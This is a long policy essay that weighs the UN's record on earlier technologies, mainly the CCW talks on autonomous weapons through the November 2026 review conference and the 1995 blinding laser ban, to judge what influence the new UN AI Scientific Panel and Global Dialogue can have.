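# What the UN's record on earlier emerging technologies predicts for its AI panel and dialogue

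## The AI panel, the dialogue and what it means for a UN body to have influence

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, each with one vote in its General Assembly. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who write a yearly report on what research shows about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Both began work in 2026.

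The UN's AI panel and dialogue are too new to have much of a record. The best available evidence of how far they might affect the risks from AI is the UN's long record with earlier technologies, including the internet, genetic engineering, biological weapons and weapons that select their own targets. Interpreting that record takes care, because people who call a UN process a success may mean that governments discussed a problem, that they signed a treaty, or that somebody stopped doing something dangerous.

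### Origins

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, proposed both bodies. Member states took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, but left the design for later. Negotiations on the design began in January 2025, with Spain and Costa Rica as facilitators. According to the calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, a first full draft followed in March, and delegations had reached their fifth reading of it by 12 May. The limit to civilian AI became explicit only in the draft of 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

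The outcome is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), a four-page text that leaves much open. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution out of expediency.

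### The Panel

The Panel's main product is one summary report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may describe how likely a harm is and how well a safeguard has worked, but they may not tell governments which safeguard to adopt. They can add shorter briefs on particular themes, and they report to the Assembly up to twice a year. They synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives them no laboratory or testing programme. The Panel also has no means of getting the results of a developer's own safety tests if the developer keeps them private.

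Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they speak for themselves and not for a government or an employer. The work is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. The Secretary-General had to choose 40 people through an open call and submit their names to the Assembly for appointment. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields together with geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

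Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not specify who decides whether a conflict is serious, when a member should step aside, or what happens if someone conceals a conflict. This gap matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Excluding such people, however, would have limited the panel's access to knowledge about the most advanced systems, much of which is held within those companies.

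Governments also disagreed over how much influence they should have on the Panel. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. The UN states in its published answers on the Panel that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This independence protects the science, but it also means that no government has approved the conclusions, so a government that dislikes them can set them aside more easily.

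### The Dialogue

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside a larger UN event. It is open to all member states, as well as to companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns call it the first universal forum with an Assembly mandate where governments and others can deliberate together on AI governance. Its seven themes include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and help for countries with little AI capacity.

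The dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and write a summary at the end. Countries don't negotiate the summary, so it doesn't commit them to anything. The UN describes this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation. Delegates can speak more freely when they don't have to negotiate the wording, but they can also leave without agreeing to anything.

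The one partial exception is that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Any such understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session opening in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue and on what terms.

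Both bodies cover only civilian AI. Military uses, including autonomous weapons, belong to other forums. This boundary is harder to apply in practice than to state in a resolution, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model.

### What neither body can do

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules for governments or companies. The UN says the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The resolution gives neither body the power to enter a data centre, test an unreleased model or demand documents from a developer. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, but companies are free not to answer its questions.

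The AI panel and dialogue have little money. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources and mandates". The General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, and required that these be public. For the first dialogue, the UN lists four contributors that helped people from developing countries take part: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

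More generous drafting could have solved the money problem, but it could not have given the two bodies authority over states, because the Assembly has almost none itself. The UN Charter lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies, but its general power is to discuss and recommend. A right to inspect AI developers would have to come from a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or from the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. The United States and China can each veto such a decision.

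### How a UN forum decides, and whom the decision binds

UN forums decide by vote or by consensus. In the Assembly, most votes need a simple majority of the states present and voting, but the Charter requires two thirds for important questions such as the budget or recommendations on peace and security. Under consensus, a text passes if no state objects. This differs from unanimity because a state can dislike parts of a text, explain its reservations and still let it pass. According to the UN's guide to its own procedures, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus.

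The General Assembly usually decides by consensus. Any one state can force a vote, but it cannot stop a majority from winning. At the meeting that adopted the AI resolution without a vote, according to the UN's account, the United States demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions. It did not demand a vote on the AI text, but that did not mean it agreed with it. In February 2026 it asked for a vote on the Panel's membership and lost by 117 to 2. According to the UN's account of that meeting, its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

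Elsewhere, states have no vote to fall back on when they disagree. Disarmament talks under the UN have traditionally sought consensus whatever their formal rules, as Prizeman (2026) notes in a paper for the UN's disarmament office. The clearest case is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols, attached treaties that states join separately. According to the UN's record of the CCW's third review conference, the treaty's parties had never decided anything by vote. A single country can therefore block a proposal, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the need for consensus when a few countries prevented progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at a later review conference. An objection can even keep a meeting from formally starting. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella,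 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the states met informally instead.

A blocked majority can sometimes take its text to another forum. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. Days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions, as *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts. The three objectors never joined the treaty, so it did not bind them.

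Serpa Soares (2016), in *UN70*, written while he was the UN's chief lawyer, explains that international law has no central organ that works as a national parliament does. States make the rules themselves, by joining treaties or through settled practice that they regard as legally required (customary law). The Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the few General Assembly decisions that do bind members, such as those on the regular budget, the admission and suspension of states, and elections to certain UN organs. These decisions concern the running of the organisation. So did the choice of the Panel's members, which is why a majority could make it over American objections. If the Assembly urged limits on dangerous AI systems, the limits would be a recommendation, however large the majority.

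Negotiators who need consensus tend to remove anything a state would refuse, which can leave a text as vague as resolution 79/325. A majority can adopt a stronger text, but the states that voted against it are less likely to carry it out. For AI risk, which states those are matters more than how many there are. If 150 countries supported a limit on the most capable systems but the United States or China rejected it, a large part of the world's frontier development would continue unchanged.

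### Five kinds of influence

A UN body without legal powers can still have influence, and so can fail to have it, in several distinct ways.

| Kind of influence | What the body brings about | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Governments take up a problem they had ignored, or take it up sooner or in different terms | The problem turns up in national laws, budgets or other negotiations that draw on the UN's work |
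| Creating shared knowledge | States that disagree about policy accept the same account of the facts | Rival governments rely on the same assessment and argue about what to do |
| Creating norms | States expect certain conduct of one another without a legal duty | A state that breaks the norm hides the breach, denies it or makes excuses |
| Creating binding rules | A treaty or protocol enters into force | The states that lead in the technology have joined |
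| Changing what developers and states do | Laboratories, companies or armies act differently than they otherwise would have | Conduct changes, and no other cause explains the change as well |

Only the last of these reduces risk directly. The others matter to the extent that they lead to it, and they need not come in order, since a norm can restrain people for decades without a treaty. A treaty can have a hundred members and still change very little if those members had no plans to do what it forbids and the states with such plans don't join. Counting signatures therefore tends to overstate the UN's influence.

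Changed conduct is also the hardest kind of influence to prove. A company that delays a model may be responding to a national law, a lawsuit, its customers or its own engineers, and a UN report may have played some part in any of these. Observers may credit the UN with a change that would have happened anyway, or miss its contribution because it took effect through a law passed by a national parliament.

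On paper, the Panel is meant to build shared knowledge and the Dialogue mostly to shape the agenda. Norms could also emerge if the 2027 consultations produce something specific. International lawyers treat some General Assembly resolutions as evidence of customary law when they are worded like rules and have very wide support. Resolution 79/325 is not such a text, because its firm duties fall on candidates for the Panel and UN officials, not on states that develop AI. Neither body has a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

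### When agreement is enough, and when it needs inspectors

Whether a body of this kind can change how states act depends largely on the type of problem they face. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes two types. In a coordination problem, every state gains from a common rule, and none gains by breaking it once it exists. In a collaboration problem, every state gains from mutual restraint, but each gains more by abandoning restraint while the others maintain it. An example with two imaginary states and invented numbers shows the difference.

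Suppose first that states A and B want to warn each other about security flaws in AI systems. A's agencies already use reporting format X, and B's use format Y. If the formats differ, neither state can process the other's warnings. In each cell, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

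The two will argue about the format, since each would rather keep its own. But suppose a UN meeting settles on X. If B later goes back to Y, its gain drops from 2 to 0, even if A does nothing in reply. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing, because a party that leaves immediately loses by leaving. Nobody has to inspect B or threaten it. A forum with no powers can solve this problem, provided it can get the two sides to agree on who adapts.

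Suppose developers in both states are close to building a system that could be dangerous. Each government can hold its developers back until safety tests are complete, or let them race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. A joint declaration in favour of restraint doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so each state would still gain a point by breaking its word.

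A penalty for cheating does change the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect a breach and *L* the loss from the resulting penalty. A state that races while the other holds back can expect 4 − *pL*, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so restraint is the better choice only if *pL* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must detect more than half of all breaches. Cheating remains the better choice if nobody inspects (*p* is zero), however large the penalty, or if inspectors detect every breach but no penalty follows (*L* is zero).

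Because states deal with each other year after year, losing the other side's future restraint is sometimes enough of a penalty to deter cheating. Suppose that the game repeats every year, that each state values a year's gain at 80% of the previous year's, and that B will race for good once it discovers that A has cheated. If A keeps the agreement, it collects 3 a year, worth 15 in all. If A cheats, it collects 4 a year until B finds out and 1 a year afterwards. Cheating is then worth about 13.9 if B takes four years to find out, which is less than A would get by keeping the agreement, but about 15.1 if B takes five, which is more. So even without formal penalties, the agreement depends on somebody noticing in time. States notice through verification, meaning inspection or monitoring that shows whether they keep their commitments. Stein doubted that repetition would often be enough between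 states. They cannot count on the game continuing forever, and when the stakes are high, the fear of being exploited pushes each of them to defect first.

AI governance involves both coordination and collaboration problems. Making national rules and technical standards compatible, one of the Dialogue's themes, is largely a coordination problem. Holding back a dangerous but profitable system looks much more like a collaboration problem, and the Panel and the Dialogue lack the tools needed to solve that kind of problem.

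They may have one other way to exert influence, which is to use evidence to change what governments believe they will gain, since those beliefs are what the numbers in the table stand for. Suppose both governments came to believe that a race would end in disaster, worth −5 to each. A would then no longer want to race against a racing B, but it would still prefer racing alone (4) to mutual restraint (3), so the agreement would still need inspectors. Suppose they also came to believe that an unsafe system would harm the state that built it even if the other held back, so that racing alone was worth 2 instead of 4. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and neither would need to watch the other. A scientific panel could in principle help bring about that shift, but it would have to persuade the governments of the leading states in particular, on a question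 where their own companies may be telling them the opposite.

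## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Panel and the Dialogue do not cover military AI. Governments discuss it mainly in Geneva, among the 128 states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those talks began in 2013 and are the UN's longest record on AI itself. They concern weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without further action by a human operator, such as a drone that searches an area for enemy vehicles and strikes whatever its software recognises as one.

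The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants new rules because it thinks people lose control of autonomous weapons once they launch them. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Many supporters of a treaty also believe that no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it becomes. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN disarmament official made that argument in August 2026. Russia and the United States answer that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

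This is mostly a collaboration problem, in the terms of the last section. An army that renounces autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them may put itself at a disadvantage. Breaches would also be hard to spot, because the same drone can fly by itself or under remote control depending on its software.

### Ten years to reach a drafting mandate

In 2013 the CCW's parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Its task, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties each time. At their 2016 review conference, the parties set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. Any party may attend it, and those who speak there, unlike the members of the Panel, represent their governments.

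The expert group first met in November 2017. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, an observer's report from that session, Acheson (2017) found that most states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. So treaty supporters have had a majority in the talks for nine years.

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. The first holds that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Another holds that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) called the first principle foundational and urged the group to spell out what the law requires of armies that use autonomous functions. Clarifying the law was worthwhile, but a state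 could accept all 11 principles without giving up any weapon it planned to build.

Supporters of a treaty then hoped that the next review conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations, but it did not. Instead, the conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols (United Nations, 2022). A "measure" could be anything from a treaty to a list of good practices.

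In early 2023, the United States explained that it was reluctant to support a treaty because it feared one would hold back useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023). It preferred a non-binding declaration of good practice for all military uses of AI. In October that year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric urged governments to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

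The parties' own decision in November 2023 was more cautious. The group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This meant producing building blocks rather than a finished text, and it left open whether any instrument would be binding. Still, it was the group's first three-year mandate. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Netherlands, which chaired the group, adds that states also asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

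The group had plenty of drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Pakistan's outline of a legal instrument and draft articles from ten states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined such ideas in a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on it between 2024 and 2026.

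Support for moving on to negotiations grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's parties could have taken up that appeal at their annual meeting two months later, but the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of countries had grown to more than 70 by the end of the group's session in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

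### What the September 2026 text would prohibit and restrict

Most treaty proposals follow a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. Many governments that agree on this structure disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

The narrow version would prohibit only weapons that no army could use within existing international humanitarian law, such as one that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Using such a weapon is already unlawful, so a state gives up nothing by agreeing. The ten-state draft articles of 2024 were of this kind, since their title refers to prohibitions "on the basis of international humanitarian law".

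The broader version would create new law. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC asked for two prohibitions in August 2026. One would ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot foresee, because of either their design or their behaviour in use. The other would ban weapons that target people. The narrow version would allow a drone that could recognise enemy soldiers as reliably as a trained human, subject to the restrictions of the second tier. The broader version would ban it, however accurate it was, because it targets people.

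The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft at the end of 2025, warns that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen any paragraph in the last week, and some did. On the final day, 4 September 2026, three diplomats told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition had put the whole text in doubt. The group adopted its report that night after deep cuts. Four days later, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

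The fullest summary of what remained is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The text first describes its subject as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator, and that can cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the moment. The description therefore covers a munition that circles over an area until it finds a tank, but not a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has picked.

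The restrictions follow. States should

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command,
- set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area,
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon,
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against the tendency of people to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

The text also repeats that nobody can shift responsibility for using a weapon to a machine, which the group had already agreed in 2019.

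France and the ICRC disagree about whether the text contains a first tier. France told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach and included clear prohibitions. The ICRC argued, in a working paper described by 日本時事新聞, that states had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. Both can be right if the prohibitions are narrow. The ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC noted had wide support, and the ban on weapons that target people were both dropped.

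Even France said the group had not settled how states should review a weapon after someone modifies it, how far a system may change the limits of its own mission, how to test it, or how to hold people accountable in practice. The United States also listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work. These questions matter a good deal for weapons that run on AI models, because a software update can change how the weapon behaves while the hardware stays the same.

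### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties had to decide in November 2026 what to do with this text. Their positions at the preparatory meeting had been far apart. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Panama saw little value in repeating the old discussions and proposed cutting them to five days a year. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say what it should contain.

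At one end of the range of proposals, the United States suggested on 4 November that the group spend five years on a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once instead of waiting for ratifications. At the other end, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed on 13 November to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that the open questions should be dealt with in the negotiation, without another round of discussion first. The conference was also considering a compromise that allowed two years.

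| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument, legal form left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the day the conference opened, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Because they disagreed, they also dropped part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working, 日本時事新聞 reports, citing the final document. The document does not name the states that objected. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance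 humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST.

Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument, and the coalition wanted a high number. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted a little over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Even on the more cautious numbers, about half of the CCW's parties wanted to start negotiating, and very few spoke against it.

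Løvold, who sides with the treaty's supporters, has published a detailed account of how that majority lost. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the compromise proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed outcome became a "framework protocol", a term that few in the room could explain. During the night supporters first settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the text was only a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

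Under the decision, the expert group must draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group has 20 days of meetings, starting on 1 March 2027. The parties also endorsed the September text and added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff. They put the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700.

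The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw a strong signal in the number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations.

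Each verdict uses a different comparison. Compared with 2023, the mandate is an advance, since the group will now draft an instrument and not just elements of one, and must make a recommendation on the legal question that earlier mandates left aside. Compared with the finished treaty by 2026 that the UN and the ICRC asked for in 2023, it is a failure. I give more weight to the second comparison because the recommendation needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 with the same objections they raised in 2026. The mandate therefore postpones the dispute about binding force without weakening either side's position.

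### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The Assembly also gives a voice to the about one-third of UN members that have not joined the CCW. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
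|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The resolution of 29 October 2026 went furthest, calling on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations. Three weeks later, the parties declined to do so.

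The size of the majority has hardly changed in four years, and changes among the opponents reveal more. The United States did not vote against the first two resolutions but voted against the next two. China abstained in 2026. As more governments became willing to negotiate in Geneva, the United States, the most powerful military state, moved away from them.

These votes also overstate how many states want a treaty soon. A state risks little by voting for a non-binding resolution, and the 163 votes in favour far exceed the 98 states that campaigners could count in Geneva a few weeks later. Some of the difference comes from states outside the CCW, and some probably comes from governments that like the idea of negotiations but would not confront the United States or Russia over it.

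### Weapons already in use

When the talks began, their supporters hoped to act before anyone fielded autonomous weapons. But the ICRC wrote in August 2026 that such weapons "are already a reality" and that an arms race was speeding up their spread.

It is harder to say how many weapons in use meet the definition. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had taken part in attacks on retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish whether any drone had chosen its own target. In Ukraine, both armies have used small drones with software that locks onto a target and completes the final approach after jamming cuts the radio link.

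A drone of that second type would often fall outside the September text, because a person chose both the target and the moment. But if its software can recognise a vehicle well enough to follow it through the last kilometre, a developer can extend the software to look for vehicles by itself. The text would then cover the drone, though an outside observer could not easily tell when the change had happened.

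Because of the delay, a treaty in 2028 would require some armies to give up or modify weapons that they have used in combat and believe to be effective. A treaty in 2013 would have required most states only to forgo weapons they did not have. Military demand was probably the main reason these weapons spread, and a treaty in 2021 might not have prevented this. But the longer armies use the weapons, the more reason the objecting states have to oppose a treaty.

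### What the defenders of the talks can point to

Governments on both sides of the argument have defended the talks. In den Bosch called the September text "a monumental result". The United States singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgement and the agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which it said had "long eluded us". In an earlier submission to the Secretary-General, it had credited the group with bringing together military, technical and legal specialists and reaching many agreed conclusions.

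For years governments meant different things by "autonomous weapons". In 2018 China proposed to count only systems that, among other features, nobody could switch off after launch, which few armies would want to build. A state could call for a ban on such weapons without restricting any of its own programmes. That is harder now that the CCW's parties have accepted one description. Negotiators in another forum could also adopt the description and the restrictions as they stand.

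At the preparatory meeting, India proposed that states use the group to report how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States suggested similar voluntary exchanges. If armies wrote the restrictions into their manuals and procurement rules, the text could change conduct without a treaty. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it has no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, though it may well have taken the same position without the talks.

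But the text won consensus partly because it commits nobody. The United Nations transcript of the group's last session shows that Turkey joined on the stated understanding that the elements created no new legal standards. Panama, which wants a treaty, also stressed that they were not binding. Of the five kinds of influence set out earlier, the talks have clearly achieved the first, since well over a hundred governments now take positions on a question that few had considered in 2013. The talks have also created a shared vocabulary, which is part of shared knowledge. There is slight evidence of a norm that a human must answer for each use of force. Defenders of the talks do not claim a binding rule. They cite texts and understanding, but no example of a weapon that an army changed or abandoned as a result.

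### Why there is still no treaty

Campaigners' most common explanation is the consensus rule. After the review conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blamed the CCW's consensus principle for "an empty agreement", in a statement quoted by Løvold. Much of the evidence supports this explanation. Most states in the talks wanted a binding instrument in 2017, and most still want one. The text shrank each time a deadline gave the objectors leverage, in September and in November. If the parties could have voted, they would almost certainly have opened negotiations on a protocol in 2026, and perhaps as early as 2021.

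But the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not prevent the same convention from producing a protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995. The rule also constrains the majority only in Geneva. The Assembly could launch treaty negotiations by a vote, and any group of states can start its own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The supporters have been in the majority for at least nine years and have done neither.

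Several of these governments put up with the consensus rule because they want the states that could use it to block agreement to take part in the talks. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned at the preparatory meeting in September against moving the subject out of the CCW. South Korea stressed the need to bring in "all major states", and India said that the convention's value lies in combining the main military powers with a wider membership. 日本時事新聞 likewise argues that Japan would be accepting limits that its neighbours did not if the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a protocol.

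That points to the second explanation, the unwillingness of the leading states, which accounts for more. The United States gave similar substantive reasons against a treaty in 2023 and 2026, without relying on procedure either time. Russia's reasons have also been consistent. A majority vote would not have changed those reasons. It would have produced a treaty without the two countries, and probably without Israel and others.

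Leading states do not form a single bloc, however, so the consensus rule lets one of them block what others might accept. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate, and Britain asked for progress without ruling one out. The United States had co-sponsored draft articles on prohibitions two years earlier and was now proposing a non-binding instrument, so it might have accepted the two o'clock wording, which no longer promised a treaty. According to Løvold, Russia refused the word "negotiate" at that point. The rule also lets more ambivalent governments stay silent while the least willing one objects. China did not have to say in November whether it would accept a binding protocol, because Russia and the United States had already kept the question from arising.

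The rule explains why the states that want a treaty do not have one in the CCW, and why the agreed wording is so thin. But even without the rule, the reluctance of the leading states would keep their armies free of new limits. That reluctance matters more to the danger that autonomous weapons pose, because those armies are among the most likely to develop and field the weapons at scale.

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal limits must now seek them elsewhere. The 2028 report gives them a reason to wait, but if they don't, they could start from the September text. Willing states could agree on a treaty faster than anything could be agreed in Geneva. They would have to accept at the outset that it might never bind Russia or the United States, and hope that it would influence both countries anyway.

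## Laser weapons, landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons by consensus in 1995, at the convention's first review conference. They had called the conference to deal with landmines, on which they achieved much less, and in 2006 they could not agree even to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. For both landmines and cluster munitions, willing states wrote a stronger treaty outside the CCW, without the states that objected.

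### A ban on blinding lasers

A portable laser can destroy parts of a soldier's retina from hundreds of metres away. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is a history of the ban by a lawyer who worked on it for the ICRC. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare blinding people with lasers illegal. Most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, and the proposal failed.

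The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At the first two, laser and eye specialists worked out what the weapons could do. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but a large majority of those present favoured new rules and suggested a CCW protocol. The ICRC sent the full findings to every government, and in 1994 it produced an eight-page brochure with blinded soldiers of the First World War on the cover.

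By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but its objection alone would have been enough to block it. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Officials who had thought such weapons were far off could now see that they were close to being sold.

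Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, which led the Pentagon to review its position, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the secretary prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and backed negotiations. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" and credited the Clinton administration's top officials.

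The protocol follows the new American policy closely. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose, so the ICRC pressed for the text to spell out the broader meaning. Armies kept their laser range-finders and target designators. Accidental blinding is not a breach, but armies must take feasible precautions against it. The ban does not cover lasers that only dazzle people temporarily.

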